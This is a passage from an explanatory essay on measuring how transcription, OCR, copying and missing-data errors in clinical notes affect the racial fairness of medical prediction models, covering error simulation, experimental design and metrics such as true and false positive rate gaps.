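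Both studies suggest how copying could affect racial groups unequally. At Pennsylvania, longer records had a larger share of duplicated text, and in Oregon, out-of-date statements were somewhat more common later in a patient's stay. A group with more chronic illness or longer stays would therefore tend to have more duplicated text and more out-of-date statements. Neither study compared racial groups, though doing so would not be difficult. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025) compared the wording of 13 million notes by patients' race, and the ten-word search requires only the notes.

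Errors in scanned and faxed pages need a separate count. The Australian figure can't be used for them, since nurses typing notes make different mistakes from OCR software reading a faint fax. To get the count, someone retypes a random sample of pages from the images, and a program compares the retyped text with the OCR output. Errors in digits should be counted separately.

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. Their published error rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears* (2025) cites rates of about 1–3% for invented content, but some of the underlying studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories and found 46 errors, including wrong drug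 names and strengths, in 2,160 pieces of information (2.1%). None of these figures can be converted into errors per 100 words.

### Whose speech the software mishears

A patient's accent cannot affect the transcript when a doctor dictates alone, but it can when an AI scribe transcribes them both. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the usual design, in which speech recognition produces a transcript and a language model turns it into a note, so mistakes in the transcript compound in the note. If the software transcribes some groups less accurately than others, their notes may be worse from the start.

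The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes their result, an average rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar did not explain it. Error rates may be even higher for other groups. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises a comparison of four varieties of English from the Pacific Northwest, in which errors were lowest for White speakers and increased for African American, Yakama (a Native American people) and Chicano speakers, in that order.

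These were not medical conversations. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded nurses' visits to patients at home in New York and ran the patients' side of the conversation through four systems. One did so badly that they dropped it. The others had these median word error rates:

| System | Black patients | White patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
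| Amazon, medical | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

The gap with Amazon's systems is as wide as the one from 2020, but the error rates come from only five Black and five White patients, not all 35 mentioned in the abstract. One patient with a quiet voice could shift a group's error rate considerably. The software did worst on short remarks, but they probably don't explain the gap, because the average remark was about 13 words long in both groups.

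This study is small, but much of the argument still depends on it. A 2026 review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, relies on it for evidence of racial differences in clinical speech recognition. Newer systems may have smaller racial gaps, so a hospital would have to test the product it intends to use.

A patient's first language also affects how accurately software transcribes their speech. Zolnoori and colleagues cite work in which Whisper made more errors with non-native accents, especially those of people whose first language is tonal, such as Vietnamese. In medical recordings, *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) found much higher error rates for Nigerian-accented English. In two of its other datasets, though, the software got medical terms right more often than words in general. In the New York recordings, the software got medical terms wrong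 more often for White patients than for Black patients, though the patients used only 21 such terms. A large gap in word error rate could therefore come with a smaller gap in the facts that reach the note.

Speech recognition errors on small words could also affect a diagnosis. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. If a nurse asks about chest pain and the patient answers "uh-uh", the transcript may contain no answer.

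Some errors in notes start with an interpreter's mistake. More than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English, and many of them speak to doctors through an interpreter. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes, had medical students act them out and played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Eleven of the mistakes reached one scribe's notes and twelve reached the other's. Nearly all the mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through (8 and 10 out of 10), but few of those in interpreting the clinician's did (3 and 2 out of 10). Occasionally a scribe's notes were more accurate than the interpreting. One scribe recorded a child's wheezing from the original Spanish after the interpreter had left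 it out. Because the mistakes were scripted, the experiment doesn't measure how often interpreters make them.

No study seems to have compared errors in AI scribes' finished notes by patients' race. Most published evaluations have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations, according to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), a proposal for how to assess these products. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap in transcripts carries over into notes. A good language model may use context to correct many garbled words, or it may turn a garbled sentence into a fluent but false one.

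### Missing tests and thinner records

A note that lacks a test result is corrupted if the laboratory produced the result and accurate if nobody ordered the test, but a model reading the note has equally little information in either case. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, measured test ordering more carefully. It paired emergency visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and urgency score.

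At the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV, doctors ordered a complete blood count in 61.3% of Black patients' visits and 63.0% of White patients' visits, a gap of 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). They also ordered the metabolic panel, a blood test that includes potassium, less often for Black patients, by 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.1). But they tested Black patients more often for troponin, a sign of heart damage, by 2.1 points. A Michigan hospital had similar results.

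These gaps are small, but before the pairing the gap in blood count testing was 9.1 points. Much of that difference arose because White patients were older on average and arrived with more urgent problems. A model is given the unpaired records, so its input contains the larger gap. Uneven test ordering may matter less for the inpatient discharge summaries that Koo used. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (2024) found that Black patients sent home from emergency departments had received less testing than White patients, but found no such gap among inpatients.

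Whole records can also be incomplete. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (2025) applied 19 common completeness requirements, such as a recorded diagnosis or a year of follow-up, to four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 requirements excluded a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. Koo's requirement of at least two visits is a similar filter, and it may have removed some of the patients with the least complete records, who would be the most exposed to missing information.

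Evidence on the length of notes is indirect. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Health Professionals' Engagement With Electronic Health Records*, used access logs for about 243,000 inpatients in Nashville and Chicago to count how often staff viewed or changed each patient's record per hour of the stay. After adjustment for illness, insurance and neighbourhood, minority patients had lower odds than White patients of being in a higher band for changes to the record, by 19% in Nashville and 23% in Chicago. Total activity was similar for Black and White patients at both hospitals, though slightly higher for Black patients in Chicago. Fewer changes could mean shorter notes, less copying or fewer corrections, and the logs don't show which.

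Missing information can't be counted without knowing what a record should contain. In *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), Getzen, Long and colleagues instead deleted information from real records, in amounts meant to imitate different levels of access to care. They removed related items together, since a record that lacks a diabetes diagnosis will usually lack the insulin as well. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Getzen and Long said that the missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for White patients, with strong disparities for diabetes and high blood pressure. Because the researchers chose how much to delete, their results are evidence of what unequal amounts of missing data would do, but they don't measure how unequal those amounts are in real records.

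Getzen and Long also point out that people with poor access to care may go to several clinics, so no single record holds their whole history. Records from other clinics may arrive as faxes or scans, which would expose these patients to more OCR errors. A hospital can check this by counting scanned pages per patient in each group.

### Why equal corruption cannot reveal unequal exposure

Suppose a model loses the same amount of accuracy for Black and White patients when 5% of the words in their notes are wrong. An experiment that corrupts 5% of the words in everyone's notes will correctly find no difference in susceptibility between the groups. But if the hospital's AI scribe gets 10% of the words wrong for Black patients and 5% for White patients, Black patients will probably get worse predictions. The experiment could not detect this disparity, however many patients it included, because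 the evaluator chose one corruption rate for everyone.

Comparing a model's results on clean and corrupted notes misses most of the harm from errors already in the stored notes. If Black patients' stored notes contain more of these errors, the resulting harm is present in the clean version and mostly still present in the corrupted one, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of it. The harm appears instead in the gap between groups on clean notes, mixed with the gap's other causes. Sarwar and colleagues treated the notes in MIMIC-III as free of errors because no study had reported any, but a lack of reports doesn't show that the notes have no errors. An evaluator should count the errors in a sample of stored notes from each group before corrupting them.

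With those counts, the evaluator can run the experiment once with every group's notes corrupted equally, to isolate susceptibility, and again with each group's notes corrupted at its own measured rate, which comes closer to what patients would face. If the results differ between groups only at the measured rates, the hospital should first check its scribe, scanners or record-keeping.

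## Making corrupted copies of clean notes

Once an evaluator has counted the errors in a hospital's own notes, a program can add similar errors to clean ones. An instruction such as "add 5% OCR errors" is too vague to program. The evaluator has to decide what the 5% is a share of, which parts of the note the program may change and what it should log. These choices would work for the four corruptions that Koo tested:

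| Corruption | The rate is a share of | May strike | Log for every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR errors | All words in the note | Any word or number with a character in the confusion table | Old and new spelling, and whether a digit changed |
| Homophone swaps | All words in the note | Words with a known pronunciation and a sound-alike | Both words |
| Note duplication | Words in the finished note | Patients with an earlier note, whole paragraphs only | Source note, its date, and any value that conflicts with a current one |
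| Missing laboratory values | Laboratory results in the note | Results, but not doses, dates or vital signs | Test, value, and whether it was abnormal |

The log should also record the position of each change and the actual error rate. If one group's notes contain fewer words that the program can alter, the same setting may introduce fewer errors into them, which would bias the comparison between groups.

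A program can correct for this by changing a larger share of the words that qualify. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word sentence in which only five words qualify. To reach a rate of 10%, the program must change one of those five.

### Programming the four corruptions

To add OCR errors, the program needs a table of characters that scanners confuse, such as O and 0, l and 1, or rn and m. In each word that contains an entry from the table, the program swaps one entry for its lookalike with a probability equal to the adjusted rate. Because rn is two characters long, the program must search for sequences as well as single characters.

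A small table of character swaps covers only some of the errors scanners make. In *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026), the most common single mistake was reading a capital I as 1, l or |, and a small o often became e, a or c. Missing characters made up 13.3% of the errors, so the program also needs a rule that deletes characters. A worse gap is that a table that only swaps letters with digits can turn 10 mg into 1O mg but can never turn a potassium of 5.9 into 3.9. To make that error, the table needs pairs of digits, such as 5 and 3, which the evaluator should be able to switch on separately.

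Homophone swaps need a pronunciation dictionary, which lists the sounds in each word. *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors* (2021) describes a basic method that uses the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. It converts a word to its sounds, finds other words whose sounds differ by fewer than a set number of edits, and substitutes one of them. This threshold determines whether the test includes dangerous errors. Requiring an exact match allows swaps such as heel to heal, but if one sound may differ, fifteen can also become fifty, and hypertension (high blood pressure) can become hypotension (low blood pressure).

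The program also needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Joshi took the first suggestion from an online word-finding service, so "did" became "deed". *Topic Stability over Noisy Sources* (2015) chose common words more often than rare ones. *Investigating the Effects of Word Substitution Errors on Sentence Embeddings* (2018) also considered how close two words are in meaning, because speech recognition relies on context as well as sound. Its simulator skipped any word missing from the dictionary. In clinical notes, many of the missing words would probably be drug names and anatomical terms, so the evaluator should add their pronunciations by hand.

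Swapping single words can't imitate an error that spans several, such as transcribing "recognise speech" as "wreck a nice beach". It also doesn't drop or add words, which dictation software does far more often than it confuses homophones. Deleting random words is easy to program and is worth adding to the test as a fifth corruption.

For duplication, the program copies paragraphs from the patient's previous note into the current one until the copied words reach the chosen share of the finished note. If the clean note has N words and the share is r, the program must add this many:

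copied words = r × N / (1 − r)

For copied text to make up 5% of the final note, the evaluator must add about 53 copied words to a 1,000-word note. A 15% share takes about 176 words, and a 30% share takes about 429. Patients without an earlier note can't receive this corruption, so the evaluator should leave them out of both the clean and the corrupted results when measuring its effect.

To remove laboratory values, the program searches for the names of tests followed by numbers. It can delete only the number, leaving "Potassium today", or delete the name as well. These should be separate settings, because a model may detect a blank but can't detect the absence of a test that the note never mentions. The program also has to find every mention of the result, since the same potassium value may appear both in a list and in the doctor's summary.

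### One sentence at 5% and 15%

In this invented sentence, a doctor pauses a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium:

> The patient denies chest pain but has a sore heel on the left; potassium 5.9, so hold lisinopril 10 mg.

It has 20 words, containing 80 letters and digits. A 5% rate therefore means one word or four characters, and 15% means three words or twelve characters.

| Corruption and rate | Result |
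|---|---|
| OCR errors, 5% of words | The patient denies chest pain but has a s0re heel on the left; potassium 5.9, so hold lisinopril 10 mg. |
| OCR errors, 15% of words | The pat1ent denies chest pain but has a s0re heel on the left; potassium 5.9, so hold lisinopril 1O mg. |
| OCR errors, 5% of characters | The pat1ent denies chest pain but has a s0re heel on the left; p0tassium 5.9, so hold 1isinopril 10 mg. |
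| OCR errors, 15% of characters | The pat1ent den1es chest pa1n but has a s0re hee1 0n the 1eft; p0tass1um 5.9, s0 ho1d 1isinopril 10 mg. |
| Homophone swaps, 5% of words | The patient denies chest pain but has a sore heal on the left; potassium 5.9, so hold lisinopril 10 mg. |
| Homophone swaps, 15% of words | The patient denies chest pane but has a soar heal on the left; potassium 5.9, so hold lisinopril 10 mg. |

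Damaging 5% of the characters affects four words, a fifth of the sentence, and damaging 15% affects eleven. The number of affected words also depends on how tightly the errors cluster. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) altered about 5% of the characters in English web pages. Swapping in lookalike letters affected 7.7% of the words, while replacing whole words with random letters affected only 4.1%.

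The sentence has only one laboratory value, which would disappear from about one copy in 20 at a 5% rate and three in 20 at 15%. Duplication at these rates would add one to four words, so duplication only makes sense for a whole note.

### Errors that change the facts

A careful reader can still work out what the doctor meant from every version in the table, even the one with eleven damaged words. Some much smaller changes would hide the doctor's meaning, such as misreading the 5.9 as 3.9. If "left" becomes "right", somebody may examine the wrong foot, and if "denies" becomes "describes", a reader will think the patient has chest pain. Each of these changes affects one word in 20, so each counts as a 5% error rate, just as "s0re" does.

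Random errors seldom change a fact that matters. Suppose a decision depends on ten words in a 1,000-word note. If a program damages each word with a probability of 5%, it will leave all ten intact in about 60% of notes (0.95^10). Even when it damages one of the ten, the meaning will often still be clear, as when "10 mg" becomes "1O mg" with a letter O. The average score may therefore barely change, even if the model gives a wrong answer every time a critical fact changes.

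People's judgments of damaged text support the distinction. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, asked ten people with medical training whether altered samples kept their meaning. The majority said yes for 87% of the samples with misspellings and other light changes, but for only 30% of those in which the program had deleted words, reversed negations, shuffled words or substituted supposed synonyms. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had clinicians rate the clinical impact of speech recognition errors in conversations between doctors and patients, and the word error rate correlated poorly with their ratings.

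A second test should therefore target the facts directly. The program makes only one change to each note, altering a dose, altering a negation or replacing "left" with "right", and the evaluator asks the model a question that depends on that fact. The evaluator should then report the number and type of changes per note, since readers would learn very little from a percentage.

The correct answer remains the one in the clean note, because the error doesn't change the patient's condition. Moradi and colleagues instead changed the correct answer when an alteration reversed the meaning of a sentence. Their method tests whether a model's answer matches the text, but a model that accurately reports the altered potassium of 3.9 is still wrong about this patient. Sometimes the error can be detected from the rest of the note. A doctor would not normally hold lisinopril because of a potassium of 3.9,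 so a good model might flag the value, and the evaluator can count how often it does.

### Every patient, clean and corrupted

The experiment should include both a clean and a corrupted copy of each patient's notes. If the evaluator corrupted the notes of half the patients and compared them with the other half, differences between the patients would be mixed up with the effect of the errors. In a group of 240 people, those differences could easily be larger than the effect.

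The placement of errors is partly random. A random seed is a number that sets a program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same errors. Using five seeds gives five differently damaged copies of each note. Averaging over the copies keeps one error that happens to hit a potassium value from deciding a patient's result. Extra seeds can't make up for a small group, though, because they add more copies of the same patients' notes rather than more patients.

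The experiment also needs several severities, such as damaging 5%, 10% and 15% of words. Within each seed, the program should draw one random number per word and use it at every severity. A word with the number 0.03 is then damaged at all three severities, and a word with 0.12 only at 15%. The 15% copy therefore contains all the errors in the 5% copy plus some new ones, so the evaluator can see the effect of the added errors. Models don't always answer the same input in the same way, so some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the errors. Submitting the clean notes twice shows how often that happens.

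The series has to start at zero, with undamaged notes going through exactly the same steps. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2024) left this out of *CancerLLM*. They tested the robustness of a model that writes cancer diagnoses by misspelling 2% to 8% of the words when building its training data. At most 0.27% of the model's diagnoses then matched the correct wording exactly, compared with 83.5% in their main experiment. They concluded that even minor misspellings can severely impair such models. But the score was no worse at 8% than at 2%, which suggests that something else in the set-up had gone wrong. A run with no misspellings would have shown whether it had.

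This design is expensive because it takes 61 runs per patient (four corruptions at three severities with five seeds, plus one clean run), or 488,000 runs for 8,000 patients. Koo used five runs per patient for each model. To reduce the cost, an evaluator could use all five seeds at the error rate measured in the hospital's own notes and one seed at the other severities.

### What Koo's settings leave open

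Koo gives a range for each corruption but no unit. For a note of 1,000 words with five letters each, the possible meanings are far apart:

| Koo's setting | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| OCR errors, 5–15% | Share of words: 50 to 150 damaged words | Share of characters, scattered at random: about 230 to 560 damaged words |
| Homophone swaps, 5–15% | Share of all words: 50 to 150 swaps | Share of words with a homophone, if one word in five has one: 10 to 30 swaps |
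| Note duplication, 30–40% | Copied text makes up 30–40% of every note | 30–40% of notes receive a whole earlier note |
| Missing laboratory values, 20–30% | Every note loses 20–30% of its values | 20–30% of notes lose all their values |

The models' steady scores would be impressive if the corruption damaged more than half the words, but not if it damaged only one in 20. Koo also doesn't say whether the rate varied from note to note within the range, and reports neither random seeds nor separate results for the low and high ends. If a 15% rate did harm and a 5% rate did not, the published averages would not show the difference.

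Koo converted the notes to lower case, but it is unclear whether this happened before or after adding the errors. If it came first, there were no capital I's or O's left to misread. The paper's lower-case example, "history" becoming "h1story", suggests that it did come first, but the list of confusable characters includes a capital O. Koo also standardised unusual symbols. If this happened after adding the errors, it could have removed a stray | or @ that a real scanner would have left in the text.

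Duplication is not possible for a patient with exactly two visits, because the model reads only one summary and there is no earlier note to copy. For patients with more visits, the model already receives the earlier summaries, so the copy repeats text that is in the prompt. This may be why duplication had so little effect.

Koo calls OCR errors the most damaging of the four corruptions, although GPT-4o-mini's overall recall was lowest with duplicated notes. Ranking the corruptions means little when their severities aren't comparable. The public code may answer some of these questions, but readers shouldn't have to run it to find out how badly the notes were damaged.

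### Checking simulated errors against real ones

One good way to check simulated errors is to compare them with real errors made from known text. The evaluator can print a few hundred clean notes, scan or fax them as the hospital normally does, and run the hospital's OCR software on them. For speech, somebody can read notes aloud to the dictation software. A program then aligns the output with the original and counts the substituted, missing and added words, the method described in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The aligned text also shows which characters or words the software confuses and how often, and these counts can replace a guessed confusion table. The evaluator should build the table from half of the notes and compare simulated with real errors on the other half.

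Simulated errors should match real ones in more than their overall rate. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, ran eight systems on 60 photographed ultrasound reports from India. Two of them, docTR and PaddleOCR, had almost the same character error rate (10.8% and 11.1%), but docTR reproduced 88.4% of the numbers exactly and PaddleOCR only 67.4%. A simulation that corrupts 11% of characters could resemble either system, and the difference matters a great deal for doses. The comparison should therefore cover numbers separately, along with the mix of error types and how strongly errors cluster on bad pages.

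An unrealistic simulation can make software look far better than it is. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, studied scanned documents in which identical-looking Latin and Cyrillic letters get mixed up. A rule-based program corrected 99.3% of these errors in simulated text but only 7.2% in real scans. Of the 359 real errors they classified by hand, 32 were whole words that had switched alphabets, a pattern that a simulator can't reproduce if it chooses each letter independently. English notes don't mix alphabets, but a model could still handle simulated errors like "h1story" well and a hospital scanner's real errors badly.

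The confusion table may also be going out of date, because many organisations now read scans with vision-language models, which generate text from an image much as a chatbot does. Lee and colleagues gave 15 systems pages that contained deliberately scrambled words. Traditional OCR software never restored the original word, whereas a specialised model called olmOCR-2-7B did so for 58.6% of them. Gemini-3-Flash restored none. Changing words in this way can repair a typing error, but it can also replace a rare word with a plausible wrong one, which a table of lookalike letters doesn't imitate. In some systems, the scrambled words also led to more mistakes in the undamaged words, up to 7.3 times as many as on a clean page.

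Finally, the evaluator should run the medical model on both the notes with real errors and the notes with simulated ones. If its predictions change more with the real errors at the same error rate, the simulation is too mild.

### How accuracy changes with severity

In an early study, Moradi and colleagues tested three pre-chatbot language models on four tasks, most of them involving a sentence or two. One model, ClinicalBERT, was 82.35% accurate at deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Its accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points when the researchers made at most one small spelling change per sample, and by about 12 points with up to four changes.

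Later, in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar and colleagues corrupted the notes of 35,774 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III. They misspelled words or removed the spaces between them in 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of cases, then used the notes to predict death. Performance was steady at error rates below 10% and declined from there. They call this decline significant in the abstract but not substantial in the results section.

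That threshold can't be carried over to a large language model. Sarwar and colleagues trained conventional classifiers, the best of which relied on how often each word appeared. Such a classifier treats "tioleted" and "toileted" as unrelated words, and the added errors increased the number of distinct words up to tenfold. A large language model can often recognise a misspelled word from its letters and the words around it.

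Joshi's results are closer to current practice. They cover a GPT model, a Llama model and the older BlueBERT, tested on text with typing errors, homophones or missing words at three severities. All three models judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about a medical note. Performance was stable (a drop of less than 5%) or better in 151 of 270 conditions, and it fell by more than half in 15.

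Joshi scored 72 combinations of model, task, corruption and severity in three or four ways each, so the 270 conditions are not separate experiments. With one score per combination, 40 of the 72 were stable or better and four fell by more than half. All four of these drops came from removing words, and none from typing errors or homophones.

Even so, this is weak evidence that missing words would ruin predictions from clinical notes. Of the 15 catastrophic scores, 12 came from the tweets and none from the questions about medical notes. A tweet is short, so deleting a few words can remove everything that reveals its mood. Joshi also deleted 10% to 50% of the words, whereas the dictation software dropped about 2.6% in the unedited drafts that Zhou and colleagues checked.

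These differences in task, model and severity explain much of the apparent disagreement. One change in a 20-word sentence is a 5% error rate, whereas Koo's models could draw on whole discharge summaries.

Some scores improved when Joshi damaged the text. In one case, the model had to classify an abstract about gallbladder cancer that the dataset labelled "digestive system disease". From the clean text, it answered "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is medically reasonable but counted as wrong. When the program garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected answer.

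## Computing true and false positive rates for each group

After a model makes predictions from the clean and corrupted notes, the evaluator counts its correct and incorrect predictions in each group. In this invented example, a model predicts which patients will return with heart failure. Each group has 1,000 patients, and heart failure affects 300 in group A and 100 in group B. "Well" means only that a patient is free of heart failure.

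| Group and notes | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Well, flagged | Well, not flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B, clean | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A, corrupted | 228 | 72 | 63 | 637 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| B, corrupted | 68 | 32 | 99 | 801 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

On clean notes, the gaps between the groups (B minus A) in TPR and FPR are both zero. On corrupted notes, the TPR gap is −0.08 and the FPR gap is +0.02. Because the clean gaps are zero, these are also the differences between the groups in how much corruption changes each rate.

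The harm also differs between the two groups. In group A, the true and false positive rates both fall, which can happen just because the model flags fewer people. In group B, the model misses more ill patients and raises more false alarms, so it has become worse at telling who is ill.

On the clean notes, this model satisfies equalized odds, a fairness standard that requires every group to have the same TPR and the same FPR. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this standard and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. On the corrupted notes, the model meets neither standard.

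Hardt, Price and Srebro preferred equalized odds to demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group. On the clean notes, the model flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B, which violates demographic parity. But heart failure is three times as common in group A, so even a perfect model would violate it. Equalized odds avoids this problem because a perfect model always satisfies it.

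### Differences, ratios and single scores

A gap can also be expressed as a ratio. On the corrupted notes, group A's FPR is 0.82 times group B's (0.09/0.11). Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. If two groups have FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01, the difference looks negligible, but one group gets false alarms at twice the rate of the other. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues also asked five research teams why their fairness papers had used differences, and all five had simply followed earlier work.

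The argument for ratios is strong for rare errors but weaker for the TPR, because the ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts detected or missed patients. Group B's TPR is 0.89 times group A's, which sounds mild, but group B's ill patients are a third more likely to be missed (0.32 against 0.24). The difference is 0.08 either way, or eight more missed patients per hundred who are ill. Differences are therefore the better choice here, provided the evaluator also reports the rates themselves so that readers can calculate ratios.

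Six racial groups make 15 pairs, so many evaluators report only the highest group's rate minus the lowest's, as *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) does for models that describe medical images. This number can mislead when the notes change. In Koo's results for Gemini, the largest gap in recall on clean notes is 0.0474, between Hispanic and White patients. With homophone swaps it is 0.0491, between Asian and White patients. The gap widened even though recall fell for none of these three groups, and for Asian patients it rose from 0.5093 to 0.5207. Zhang and colleagues instead report each group's largest gap from any other group, which at least shows who is affected. But to measure the effect of corruption, the evaluator needs to compare the same two groups on both versions of the notes.

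Some scores merge the TPR and FPR gaps into one number. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit, takes the larger gap, which would be 0.08 for the corrupted notes above. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) compares White and non-White patients by the average absolute odds difference, which is the mean of the two absolute gaps and would be 0.05 here. Neither number shows which group had worse results, or whether the problem was missed illness or false alarms.

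Single scores are also unreliable when groups are small. The guide's example has 18 people in three groups, and its equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. This is because the model wrongly flags both people without the condition in one group and does not flag the only such person in another.

### What the errors cost patients

If the model misses a patient's heart failure, the patient may go home without a follow-up appointment and come back sicker. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan, some worry and perhaps a wrong diagnosis in the record, which later doctors may copy. If group B had group A's rates on the corrupted notes, the model would miss 24 patients in group B and wrongly flag 81. It misses 32 and wrongly flags 99, so the disparity adds eight missed patients and 18 false alarms.

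For most diagnoses, missing a patient who has the disease matters more than a false positive. Zhang and colleagues prioritize the TPR gap for this reason, and so does *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), which examined a model that identifies depression from health records. It adds that doctors often already underdiagnose some high-risk groups, so a low TPR may make that underdiagnosis worse.

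False positives matter more when the label itself can harm the patient. *FairLens* (2020) found that a diagnosis model overpredicted mood disorders in young Black patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. A doctor who sees a psychiatric label may take the patient's physical complaints less seriously.

The FPR is also harder to compare between groups, because it depends on which patients without the condition are in each group. If group B included another 300 patients with broken wrists, and the model flagged none of them for heart failure, its clean FPR would fall from 0.10 to 0.075 (90/1,200), even though nothing had improved for the patients already in the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this argument about predictions of reoffending, and shows that making predictions less accurate can lower a group's FPR. A lower FPR on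 corrupted notes is therefore an improvement only if the TPR does not fall too.

### Why precision differs when the rates are equal

Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct. On the clean notes, it is 240/310, or 0.77, for group A and 80/170, or 0.47, for group B, although the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Heart failure is rarer in group B, so there are fewer ill patients to flag correctly and more well patients to flag by mistake. If p is the share of the group that has the condition, then

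precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

This rearranges an equation from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which studied a tool for predicting reoffending. It implies that an imperfect model cannot have the same precision, TPR and FPR in two groups if the condition is more common in one of them.

In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a condition affects 50% of one group and 30% of the other. With the same cut-off for both groups, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%. A lower cut-off for the second group brings both its error rates close to those of the first, but its precision, calculated with the formula above, then falls to about 54%.

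Precision still matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a flag. In group B, more than half the flags are wrong even on clean notes. But unequal precision is poor evidence that a model treats a group unfairly, because it can result entirely from the disease being more common in one group than another. Precision can also hide damage from corruption. In group A, corruption raises precision slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78, while the model misses 12 more ill patients.

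### Averaging over many diagnoses

Koo's models predict 46 categories at once, so computing a single TPR requires a way to combine them. Pooled averaging divides the total number of diagnoses the model found by the total number the patients had. Per-diagnosis averaging calculates the TPR for each diagnosis and takes the mean. Per-patient averaging calculates the share of each patient's diagnoses that the model found and takes the mean. Machine-learning papers such as *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (2019) call these micro-, macro- and instance-averaging.

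The choice can decide which group seems worse off:

| Diagnosis or average | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 80 of 100 (0.80) |
| Leukaemia | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 6 of 10 (0.60) |
| Pooled TPR | 92 of 110 (0.84) | 86 of 110 (0.78) |
| Per-diagnosis TPR | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The pooled rate mostly reflects heart disease, so group A looks better served. The per-diagnosis average gives leukaemia the same weight as heart disease, which puts group B ahead. *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (2015) points out that rare labels have more influence on this kind of average. That helps in noticing neglected diseases, but it also means that ten leukaemia patients count as much as a hundred heart patients.

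Per-patient averages can disagree with pooled ones when some patients have many more diagnoses than others. Suppose half the patients in each group have two diagnoses and half have ten:

| Patients or average | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Found in each patient with two diagnoses | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Found in each patient with ten diagnoses | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Per-patient TPR | 0.75 | 0.60 |
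| Pooled TPR | 7 of 12 (0.58) | 8 of 12 (0.67) |

Pooling gives more weight to the sickest patients, who contribute most of the cases. *Consistent Classification* treats pooled and per-patient averaging as equivalent across a whole population, but it averages the counts before dividing. If the evaluator calculates each patient's rate first, as in the table and in Koo's recall@10, the two methods still give different results however large the sample.

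A good average can also hide a diagnosis that the model handles badly. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the model finds only half the cases in one of three classes, yet pooled recall is 80.0%. Giving each class equal weight lowers recall to 74.4%. The model in *FairLens* overpredicted hypertension and anxiety but underpredicted schizophrenia and substance use in the same group of young Black patients. A single rate for that group, combined across diagnoses, would hide these opposite errors.

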